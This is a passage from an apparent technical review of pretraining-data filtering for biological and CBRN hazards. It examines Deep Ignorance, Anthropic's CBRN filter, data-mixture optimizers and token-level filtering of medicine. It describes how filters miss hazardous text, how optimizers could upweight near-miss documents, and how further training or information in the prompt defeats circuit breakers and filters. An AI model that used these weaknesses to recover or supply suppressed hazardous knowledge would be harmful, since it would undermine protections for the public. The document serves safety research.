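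People set the objective, the budget and the features the programs could use, such as length, variety of wording, predictability, topic and format. Some experiments added counts of factual and reasoning errors. None of the features concerned hazards, and the main text does not describe anyone reading the selected documents.

The two winning programs are easier to analyse than CLIMB's clusters because each is a short piece of readable code. The one that targeted loss picks a third of its documents at random and the rest through contests among three random candidates. A hazardous document that the filter missed and that won every contest would be about 2.3 times as likely to be selected as an average one. For the program that targeted benchmarks, the figure is 1.5. A rule that kept only the top 2.6% could make such a document up to 38 times as likely to be selected, and about one program in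 12 worked that way in the searches that targeted loss. The agents were looking for better scores, which varied data happened to improve, and nobody told them to avoid such rules for safety reasons.

The gains were small. At 1.3 billion parameters, neither winning program gave a lower loss than random sampling from ClimbMix, and the benchmark improvements were not statistically significant.

*Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to write instructions for cleaning 672 billion tokens of academic web text. One model looks for defects in sample documents, a second writes cleaning instructions, a third carries them out, and a fourth rates the results from 1 to 10. After 30 rounds for each category of text, the system applies the highest-rated instructions to the whole category. The rating measures document quality, and in the selection step as described, no human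 approves the instructions.

Medicine made up about 32% of the tokens both before and after cleaning, yet the researchers report particularly large gains on knowledge tests, including 13.5 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Cleaning can therefore strengthen a model's technical knowledge without raising a domain's weight. If an earlier filter missed a hazardous document, cleaning could also strengthen the model's hazardous knowledge by removing the clutter around the dangerous part.

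Agents have also done well at choosing data for later training. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), coding agents selected instruction data for models that handle images and text, and matched strong published methods within ten attempts. They mostly adjusted variants of one approach, and explored more widely only when the researchers required them to cite and adapt an earlier method at each step. The people who set up such a search therefore still have considerable influence over which rules the agents try.

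## Deep Ignorance: refilling a filtered corpus with near-miss documents

Unlike DoReMi and RegMix, Deep Ignorance starts from a hazard filter. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, and for at least one model they filled part of the gap with extra near-miss documents. They set the proportions by hand, but their experiment appears to be the closest published test of what happens when an optimizer gives near-miss documents more weight.

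The study came from EleutherAI (a non-profit that trains and releases open models), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford. It concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Users can easily remove safeguards that a developer added after training, so the researchers tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### The training data and the two-stage filter

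Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a deduplicated copy of DCLM, about 410 million web documents that a quality classifier had already selected. The other 50 billion were for annealing:

| Source | Share of annealing tokens |
|---|---|
| New DCLM web pages | 50.0% |
| Academic papers and abstracts | 22.9% |
| Flan (instructions and answers) | 16.9% |
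| Wikipedia | 7.4% |
| StackExchange (question-and-answer forums) | 2.8% |
| Small sets of biology, chemistry and physics questions | under 0.1% |

This mixture resembles the annealing mixture of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, but contains more science. O'Brien and colleagues say they "indirectly" optimized it for WMDP's biology questions. They needed a baseline with some knowledge of the subject, or the filter would have had nothing to remove. But this means they had already weighted the mixture toward subjects close to the hazardous one, much as an optimizer targeting a related benchmark might.

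The first stage of the filter is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Deep Ignorance drew them from papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as containing proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. A language model extracted specialised terms from 15,231 of these papers, then judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Deep Ignorance also compared each term's frequency in the labelled papers with its frequency in general biology papers, and dropped terms that were common across biology. Any document with at least two blocklist terms goes to the second stage.

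That stage is a classifier fine-tuned from a small language model called ModernBERT. It scores each document in chunks, and the filter removes the document if any chunk gets a probability above 0.0105 of containing proxy knowledge. At this threshold, the filter can remove a document that the classifier rates as almost 99% likely to be harmless. For example, it removed a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic. Even when the team ran both stages on all the data, building and running the filter added less than 1% to the compute for training a model.

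The 98% recall and 44% precision that Shilov and colleagues quote are for the blocklist, not the ModernBERT classifier. The recall figure is probably too high, because the hazardous examples in the test set are scientific papers like those that supplied the blocklist's terms, rewritten versions of such papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The test set would not include a hazardous web page written in plain language with none of the terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the training data itself, because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult, so the number of hazardous documents that got through is unknown.

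### More flagged documents in the technical data

The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The difference is small, but the annealing figure is an average across very different sources.

As a rough estimate, if the blocklist flagged web pages at the same rate in the annealing data as in the pretraining data, about 1.7 million of the 8.3 million flagged annealing documents were web pages and the other 6.6 million came from the remaining sources. O'Brien and colleagues report that the vast majority of removed documents were academic text or web pages. If nearly all of the 6.6 million were academic, the blocklist flagged about a fifth of the academic documents, or two and a half times the rate for web pages.

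If a domain's miss rate is proportional to its flagged share, as in the earlier estimate for CLIMB's clusters, academic text would contain about two and a half times as many missed documents per million as web text. This assumes that the filter is equally accurate on both, which is doubtful. Still, annealing gives extra weight to the kind of text in which this filter found the most to remove, so developers should look hardest for misses at that stage.

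### Which models received the extra near-miss documents

The strong filter uses only the blocklist, in both pretraining and annealing, and removes everything it flags. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way, but in annealing it sends flagged documents to the classifier, which rejects 4.96% of all annealing documents and clears another 4.40%. The two filters therefore differ only in annealing, which accounts for 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

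Filtering leaves fewer tokens for training. O'Brien and colleagues generally compensated by training for slightly more than one pass over the remaining data, which repeats both harmless documents and hazardous ones the filter missed. For the weak filter's annealing data, they replaced the rejected documents with others that had triggered the blocklist but passed the classifier, to keep the amount of science similar.

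If these near-miss documents replaced the filtered ones one for one, their share of the annealing documents rose from 4.40% to 9.36%. The group includes hazardous documents that the classifier wrongly cleared, so those would also have become about twice as common. A learned mixture could cause the same problem, although this increase is modest compared with the 6.4-fold rise in science that RegMix produced when it targeted MMLU.

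The appendix describes several more combinations of filters, not all of which used refilled data. The paper reports refilling only for the weak filter, which used the blocklist alone in pretraining and both stages in annealing. Another model, which used both stages throughout, probably trained on the same refilled annealing data, though the paper doesn't say so. The strong filter can't have used this kind of refilling, because it has no classifier to clear the replacements. Unlearning, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a June 2025 model whose name refers to a 5% ModernBERT filter and to replacement with escalated documents. This fits the paper's account, though a model's name is weak evidence.

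### Scores with and without the near-miss documents

Deep Ignorance tests biothreat proxy knowledge in two ways. The robust multiple-choice version uses the 868 WMDP biology questions that are hard to guess. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and never presents the answer choices together. Instead, the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

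EleutherAI's page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists these scores in percent. The last column is the average score on MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP robust | WMDP cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
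| Blocklist | Both stages, refilled (the weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages, probably refilled | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Both stages, threshold 0.5 | Both stages, threshold 0.5 | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |

Both main filters lowered the cloze score to about chance. Multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for answering such questions.

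Adding near-miss documents had no clear effect on either score. The model with the weak filter scored 1.4 points lower than the strongly filtered one on the multiple-choice version and just over two points higher on the cloze version. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.6 points, before counting any differences between training runs, so both gaps could be noise. Of the two models that used both filter stages in pretraining, the one with the probably refilled annealing data scored 1.5 points lower on multiple choice and half a point higher on cloze than the one annealed on blocklisted data.

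On MMLU, the model trained with the weak filter scored 1.6 points higher than the one trained with the strong filter and nearly matched the unfiltered model. If that gain is real, optimizing the data mixture for MMLU would have favored the refilled data, in this case with no measurable harm. But the gain may be noise, since before annealing the model with only the blocklist scored 43.5% on MMLU and the model with both filtering stages scored 41.0%, even though the second model's data had kept more science. The general average is even less informative, because almost all of the weak filter's advantage over the unfiltered model came from LAMBADA, a reading test.

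O'Brien and colleagues plotted scores for benign biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They describe the filters' effects on general capabilities, including these questions, as minor, but they claim no apparent net loss only for abilities outside biology. The filter probably had at least some effect on ordinary biology, since the removed documents included a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease and a study of hepatitis B patients.

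### Scores before annealing

EleutherAI also published scores from before the annealing stage, which make it possible to see what the extra science did. Here the two WMDP scores are averaged:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing data | WMDP before | WMDP after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unfiltered | 37.2 | 39.7 | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.5 | 29.9 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
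| Blocklist | Both stages, refilled | 29.5 | 30.4 | 43.5 | 44.8 |
| Both stages | Both stages, probably refilled | 29.1 | 30.5 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 29.1 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |

The WMDP average rose during annealing in every case, and most for the unfiltered model. Among the filtered models, the largest increase was in one whose annealing data contained no near-miss documents of the kind used for refilling, so those documents cannot explain all of the increases. Familiarity with the test format is a plausible cause. When the researchers trained two finished models, one unfiltered and one weakly filtered, on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after running the blocklist on them, the robust WMDP score of each model rose by about two points.

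The scores before annealing also show the effect of near-miss documents over a longer period of training, though without extra weight on those documents. By then, the model with both filter stages had trained for 500 billion tokens on data that included the documents the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared. The blocklist-only model had trained on none of them. The two models averaged 29.1% and 29.5% on WMDP, respectively, so training on the cleared documents produced no gain that the test could detect.

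### How close the near-miss documents were

This result is mildly encouraging for a developer who worries that an optimizer will undo a filter's effect. An optimizer could do that only if the remaining text substituted for the removed text, and here it did not, at least for the questions in WMDP.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would explain this, which is that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. They tested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder than the other to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and was more vulnerable to prompts full of examples of compliance. If the hypothesis is right, no amount of training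 on general biology papers can replace training on specialised ones.

The low threshold is a less reassuring explanation. The refilling used only documents that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless, and some probably had little to do with biology. The two filters' results differed most often on StackExchange posts, and one random sample of removed posts included a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Many of the documents used for refilling may count as near misses only because they contain two blocked terms.

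The model filtered at a threshold of 0.5 gives better evidence about documents closer to the cutoff. Its filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, yet produced more than half of the weak filter's effect on the multiple-choice score. But the model's cloze score was 29.4%, compared with 25.7% for the model filtered at both stages with the low threshold. It seems to have learned something from the documents between the two thresholds, some of which were near misses and some plain misses. A developer with a filter like this one would leave those documents in the corpus, where an optimizer could give them several times their original weight, though nobody has tested this.

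A rise in the WMDP score would not be conclusive either. In another experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the labelled papers with false technical content, then added the rewritten papers to the annealing data. They expected this to suppress the models' knowledge further, but it often increased WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. An optimizer that favours technical biology could raise the score in the same way, without adding much real knowledge.

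### Limits of the comparison

The experiment did not isolate the effect of refilling. Unlike the strong filter's annealing data, the weak filter's keeps the documents that the classifier cleared and adds more of them. Separating the two effects would take a third model trained with the cleared documents at their original weight.

If the replacements were of average length, they totaled only about 2.5 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the training run. By comparison, CLIMB put 61% of a mixture into a single cluster that included biology.

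Deep Ignorance fixed the mixture before filtering, did not search for a new one afterwards, and did not use an optimizer to choose the replacement documents. An optimizer would choose documents because they improved its metric, which could lead it to the most useful near misses.

All the models were the same size and had relatively little training. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, compared with 58% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 65% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A more capable model might connect facts from ordinary biology papers that these models could not. WMDP also tests only proxies for hazardous knowledge.

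### Further training on related text

A model can score low because it lacks knowledge or because it fails to show what it knows. To distinguish these, O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models further on papers about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. All the models' scores rose, but they report that the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered baseline.

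Deep Ignorance ran the same test on circuit breaking, a post-training technique that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. The technique lost its effect after a small amount of further training. Even training on Wikipedia text, which isn't specifically about biological threats, restored much of the hidden knowledge. Training on the same text did not change the filtered models' scores.

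The amount of training a model needs to learn a subject is more direct evidence about its original training data than a low test score is. If the model's knowledge were only hidden, unrelated training might bring it back. But if the model needs hundreds of millions of relevant tokens and still falls short, it probably did not learn the subject from its original data. A developer could run the same comparison before and after optimizing a mixture. This might reveal a change that WMDP misses, because a model that knows more technical biology could start with the same score and then learn faster.

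Deep Ignorance describes its models as resistant to such retraining but does not claim that they would withstand any amount of it. In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much text. The researchers expect that getting good material would be the harder part, since WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is about how difficult it is to teach the model, and it would weaken if suitable text became easy to find.

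Glarou and Jaggi found much faster recovery in their medical experiment, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because predicting papers is easier to relearn than answering questions about them. They also found that, in a model with 521 million parameters, suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining kept performance on medical tasks low for longer than removing the documents did.

### Information supplied in the prompt

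Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information given in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from abstracts of the labelled papers. Each model answered the questions once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

The filtered models did little better than guessing when they answered from memory, but when given the abstract they came close to the unfiltered model, remaining slightly behind. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no model withstood an attack that combined further training with text in the prompt.

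Evidence that the training data lacked hazardous knowledge therefore applies only to the model on its own. If the model can search the web or a library of papers, the inability argument also has to cover what it can find there. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text directly, which limits how much the model adds. The model would contribute by explaining and applying what it finds.

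That contribution probably depends on near-miss documents. A model needs ordinary technical biology to make sense of a specialised abstract, and a mixture optimizer that upweights science adds more of that biology to the training data. The optimizer could therefore make a model better at using hazardous text while its score when answering from memory stays at chance. To detect this, a developer would have to test the model with such text in the prompt before and after changing the mixture.

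## Anthropic's CBRN filter: a threshold chosen to spare benchmark scores

O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold so low that they removed documents their classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. In an experiment Anthropic published the same month, August 2025, Chen and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice, picking a threshold at which none of their ordinary benchmark scores fell significantly. Their filtered model kept about two thirds of its measured CBRN knowledge. They also found that the classifier with the best test score did not improve the filter when they added it.

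### The classifiers and their test

The filter gives each document a harmfulness score and removes the document if the score exceeds a threshold. The team compared several ways of producing the score:

| Classifier | How it judges a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
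| Prompted | Follows a "constitution", here a written account of what counts as harmful CBRN content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Looks at words and pairs of adjacent words | Something orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
| Named entities | Measures how densely terms from a list of harmful names occur | Plain text matching, the cheapest of all |

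The researchers had no labelled documents to test these on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version without safety training answered questions from WMDP to produce the harmful ones.

The prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 on these documents, and the fine-tuned one had 0.94. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high. But the prompted classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have cost too much to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so the team scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried using the list of names to flag further documents, and using the prompted classifier as a second step, presumably to recheck what the first step had flagged.

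The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove. This checks the filter's precision, but it can't show how many hazardous documents the filter missed.

### Paired models and the 33% reduction

To measure the effect of filtering, the team pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The team drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of examples without repeating documents. O'Brien and colleagues generally repeated documents to replace the ones they removed. The post describes no new search for mixture weights after filtering.

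For multiple-choice tests, the team reported a relative score:

(accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

The relative score is 1 if filtering left accuracy unchanged and 0 if it reduced the model to guessing. At the chosen threshold, WMDP accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. The relative score is therefore (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25), or about 0.67, which corresponds to the reported 33% reduction.

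Both accuracies have an error of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. So the filter almost certainly had an effect, but its size is rather uncertain.

The remaining two thirds could come from hazardous documents that the filter missed, from near-miss documents that cover part of the same ground, or from skill at multiple-choice tests. Deep Ignorance gives some reason to suspect test-taking skill. By the same formula, its strong filter cut the robust multiple-choice score by only 42% but eliminated the advantage over guessing on the cloze questions. Chen and colleagues report no cloze test, so it's unclear how much of their two thirds is knowledge. But their unfiltered model scored well below the 46% that always picking the longest answer earns on WMDP's biology questions, so it can't have relied much on that strategy.

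Either way, the result doesn't support an inability argument. The model was also weak before filtering. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that leading models score 40% to 90% on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks, depending on the subject and the difficulty of the questions. If a model at 80% lost the same third of its advantage over guessing, it would still score about 62%, though it is unknown whether a stronger model would lose the same fraction. WMDP also has no radiological or nuclear questions, so the experiment can't show whether the filter worked on those categories.

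### The best classifier on paper

The two-step filter should have been the strongest, since it added the classifier with the best F1 score, 0.96. But the model trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered model did. The increase may be noise, because a relative score of 1.05 would amount to less than half a percentage point of accuracy. It's safer to conclude that the filter did nothing than that it made the model more dangerous, but even having no effect is a poor result given the classifier's F1 score.

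Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones they used for testing (a distribution shift). They add that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

The synthetic test was easier than filtering a web crawl. One model wrote all the test documents as answers to exam questions, whereas a real document might be a long paper with one dangerous paragraph, a forum thread or a badly scanned manual. The prompted classifier also ran on the model that wrote the test documents, which may have inflated its score. The failure is more striking because the harmful documents came from WMDP questions and the finished models were also tested on WMDP. Good performance on the synthetic documents should have been more likely to carry over to that test than to any other.

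If the second step only rechecked flagged documents, it could clear some of them but could not flag any that the first step had missed. That would explain a weaker filter. The prompted classifier may have correctly cleared many documents, since near-miss documents can also raise WMDP scores.

An F1 score also depends on how common hazardous documents are, so it can mislead even when the documents look the same as those in the test set. Suppose a classifier has a precision and recall of 0.96 on a test set that is half hazardous. It then wrongly flags 4% of harmless documents. In a corpus where one document in 1,000 is hazardous, the same classifier would catch 960 of the 1,000 hazardous documents in every million and wrongly flag about 40,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 2%, and its F1 score would fall below 0.05.

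Changing a mixture has a similar effect on recall. Suppose a filter catches 98% of hazardous text written like a textbook and 70% of hazardous text written in plain language. If a tenth of the hazardous text in the original mixture is in plain language, the filter misses 4.8% of all hazardous text. If new weights raise that tenth to a half, it misses 16%, even though it still classifies every document the same way.

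The shift that caused the two-step filter to fail was probably larger than most mixture changes, since new weights only change how often the model trains on real documents that the filter has already classified. A developer who knows the filter's error rate in each domain can recalculate the overall rate under the new weights, but a single F1 score from a synthetic test isn't enough to do this. New annealing data is a harder case, especially rewritten or model-written text, because the filter may never have processed anything like it.

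Anthropic ran into a related problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Real conversations often fell into grey areas that synthetic data hadn't captured well, and the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of current events. A second tool classified those correctly because it reviewed several flagged conversations together and so had more context. A second step can therefore help, despite the trouble with the two-step CBRN filter.

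Testing on real documents doesn't guarantee independence either. In their medical experiments, Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier to select training data and to define some of the evaluation data, and they warn that the two may share blind spots. They also tested on outside collections, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### How the threshold was an optimization

A lower threshold removes more text. The team trained models at several thresholds and plotted the loss of CBRN knowledge against the loss of useful abilities. They describe the goal as the largest possible drop in the first and the smallest possible drop in the second. Their selected threshold, 0.939, behaves like the solution to this problem:

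minimize H(t), subject to Bⱼ(t) ≥ 1 − εⱼ for every harmless test j

Here H(t) is the relative WMDP score at threshold t, Bⱼ(t) is the relative score on harmless test j, and εⱼ is the largest drop on that test that counts as insignificant. The harmless tests were prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions.

This objective includes a hazard term, unlike a mixture optimizer's, but the harmless tests limit how much the filter may remove. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, so scores in those subjects would normally be the first to limit the filter. A developer who added a virology exam to the harmless tests would probably get a more lenient filter, while one who tested only prose and code could filter much more strictly. The pressure to keep capability scores high can therefore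 weaken a hazard filter before any mixture optimizer runs.

The word "significantly" also matters, because if the science questions had the same ±0.4 error as WMDP, a drop of a full point between the two models would not count as significant. Noisy tests therefore allow stricter filtering, because the losses it causes are harder to detect. The prose and code scores have a different problem. The team calculated them as 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity, so a 2% rise in perplexity gives a score of 0.98. That looks negligible on a chart beside WMDP's 0.67, but the two scales don't measure comparable things.

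Picking the best of several thresholds also tends to overstate the result, since part of the best threshold's lead may be luck. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which gives an idea of the noise. Training a new pair of models at 0.939 would test the 33% figure more fairly.

There is a good case for the team's choice. The science that might help an attacker also helps students, doctors and researchers, and virology contributes to vaccines. Where hazardous documents are rare, lowering the threshold mostly removes harmless ones. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also add protections later, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers, so the filter doesn't have to be the only safeguard.

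However, the benefit is small if the aim is a model that lacks the capability. A filter that preserves benchmark scores but leaves most of the measured hazardous knowledge in place reduces risk somewhat, but the developer still needs every other protection. Those protections have gaps too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers didn't cover traffic through its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. The argument that later protections can make up for a weak filter hardly applies to open-weight models, because users can remove those protections. If the score is roughly a probability, a threshold of 0.939 also keeps documents that the classifier rates as 90% likely to be hazardous, which seems hard to defend for an open-weight model.

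A better data mixture might reduce the conflict between strict filtering and benchmark scores. If the MMLU gain from Deep Ignorance's refilled data holds up, a developer could set a stricter threshold and recover the lost scores by adding harmless biology data. Optimization would then support the filter, provided that the developer sets the threshold according to the hazard before trying to recover the scores.

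Other researchers try to avoid the choice between missing hazards and losing useful text. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Shilov and colleagues train on everything but steer unwanted knowledge into a part of the model that they can remove. On Wikipedia text, their method gave a better trade-off than either a weak filter that removed only biology articles or a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and describes a similar method with a removable module for each dangerous subject. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this method worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic hasn't used it in any production model, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate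 the two.

### A difference of losses that can remove or select

The holdout-loss classifier needs a "canary" model specialised in harmful CBRN text. The team made one by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents, and another by putting such documents in the prompt of a model without safety training. The score of a document x is in effect

s(x) = ℓ_base(x) − ℓ_canary(x)

where ℓ is a model's loss on the document. The classifier flags x if the canary predicts it much better than the base model does. Both versions scored below the fine-tuned classifier on the synthetic test, and the team didn't use either to filter the corpus.

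DoReMi's excess loss is also a difference between two models' losses, but there a large difference earns a domain more weight. What the number means depends on which text the specialised model learned from. Suppose a developer selects training data by how much better a science model predicts a document than a general model does, and that the losses on two documents are:

| Invented losses | General model | Science model | Canary |
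|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous paper | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Harmless virology review | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.45 |

The hazardous paper and the review both have a selection score of 0.5, so the developer would favour them equally. Their hazard scores are 0.6 and 0.45. Most of each hazard score comes from the document being technical biology, which leaves only a narrow range, between 0.45 and 0.6, for a threshold that filters out the paper but keeps the review.

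Comparing the canary with the science model instead of the general one would give scores of 0.1 and −0.05, which removes most of what the documents have in common. The gap between the scores is no wider, but harmless biology would no longer get a high hazard score just for being biology. A developer who already trains a specialised model for data selection could try this with little extra work, though Chen and colleagues don't report testing it.

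### What 2026 disclosures say about the order

Recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic say little about whether hazard filtering runs before or after data selection.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering" as steps before training. It doesn't specify their order or name a CBRN filter. Its section on illegal content mentions keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. The summary also says that OpenAI generates synthetic data where specialised training data is scarce, which could change the share of technical text after a filter has run. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI attributes part of an improvement in alignment to the composition of the pretraining data but gives no details.

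Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". It doesn't say what the classification was meant to detect or when it ran. The summaries that Anthropic (2026) published for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 use almost the same words.

Anthropic's safety case for these models doesn't depend on their lacking hazardous knowledge. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. Whatever pretraining filter Anthropic used, the model still has a great deal of virology knowledge. It scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The protections listed in the card include classifiers that screen use in real time, access controls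 and security for the model's weights.

The clearest statement about a CBRN filter comes from the model card for OpenAI's open-weight model. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote there that it had filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Reusing filters saves effort and may be sound, but GPT-4o was an older model, and its training data probably differed from the new model's. OpenAI would have needed to measure the filters' error rates again on the new corpus to know whether they still held.

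## Medicine removed and biology kept: whether neighbouring text restores a capability

Suppose a hazard filter makes no mistakes, and an optimizer then triples the share of text on related subjects. Every added document is a near miss that the filter was right to pass. The model could still regain the filtered capability if it can infer the missing subject from the related text. Deep Ignorance found no clear sign of this when its researchers refilled a small part of the annealing data with near-miss documents, but all its models were the same size, so it did not test whether the result depends on model size.

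Nobody appears to have run this test with a real data-mixture optimizer. The closest experiments remove one subject, keep a neighbouring one at its ordinary share, and repeat the comparison at several model sizes. Rathi and Radford removed medicine and kept biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins and kept non-viral ones.

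### Where medicine ends and biology begins

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because the models they could train were too weak to show real ones. They counted as medicine anything that could be useful in a clinic, including symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology, immunology and neurology. They kept epidemiology, public health, and non-medical biochemistry and genetics. The filtered data therefore still contained plenty of text closely related to medicine, especially because it came from FineWeb-Edu, which is richer in biomedical text than ordinary web data.

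The study trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared three kinds of filtering. Document removal drops every document that a classifier labels medical. Loss masking works on individual tokens, leaving medical tokens in the text as context but excluding them from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also excludes them from the loss, and it replaces each one with a blank placeholder so the model can't read it as context either.

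The token methods need a label for every token. To get these labels, the researchers ran a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, on Google's Gemma 2 9B and had Claude pick out the medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The researchers then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to reproduce these labels and used it to scan the corpus.

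The researchers tested thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. When both methods reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document removal did.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The main results are in units of compute. A model trained on filtered data with compute C reaches some loss on medical text. An unfiltered model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount, C_b. The slowdown is

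S = C / C_b

Rathi and Radford plotted the unfiltered models' loss against compute on logarithmic axes and took C_b as the compute at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document removal.

Such large numbers can come from moderate differences in loss. If the unfiltered loss falls in proportion to C^(−α), and the filtered model's loss is ρ times the unfiltered model's at equal compute, then

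S = ρ^(1/α)

With an assumed α of 0.1, a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a loss 1.4 times as high, and a slowdown of 7,000 to a loss 2.4 times as high. The 7,000 figure also seems to depend on extrapolating the line beyond the data. When model size and training data grow together, compute grows roughly as the square of model size, so 1/7,000 of the compute would be enough to train a model of about 22 million parameters, while the smallest model in the series had 61 million.

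The slowdown, S, grew with model size for both document and token filtering. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. If the filtered loss falls in proportion to C^(−β), with β smaller than the unfiltered exponent α, then S grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α) even as the filtered model improves. An inability argument depends on what the model can do, so a widening gap supports it less than a low absolute score does.

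### Exams and written answers

Rathi and Radford gave exams only to the largest models, because the smaller ones did badly even without filtering. All the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one from the US licensing exam. Scores in the other sciences and in non-science subjects held up, though biology dipped slightly under token filtering, as one would expect for a subject close to medicine.

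When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat. The model trained with document removal could still name chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments for lung cancer. These are single examples, but Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the document-filtered model's answers better overall than those from the token-filtered models.

A simple classifier reading the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical tokens from others almost as well as one reading the unfiltered model's. It did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. This is probably because a model can easily recognize vocabulary as unfamiliar without knowing what it means.

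### Medical passages in documents that pass

Document removal probably did so much worse because medical text is scattered through documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, so at least 19% were more than a tenth medical and still passed.

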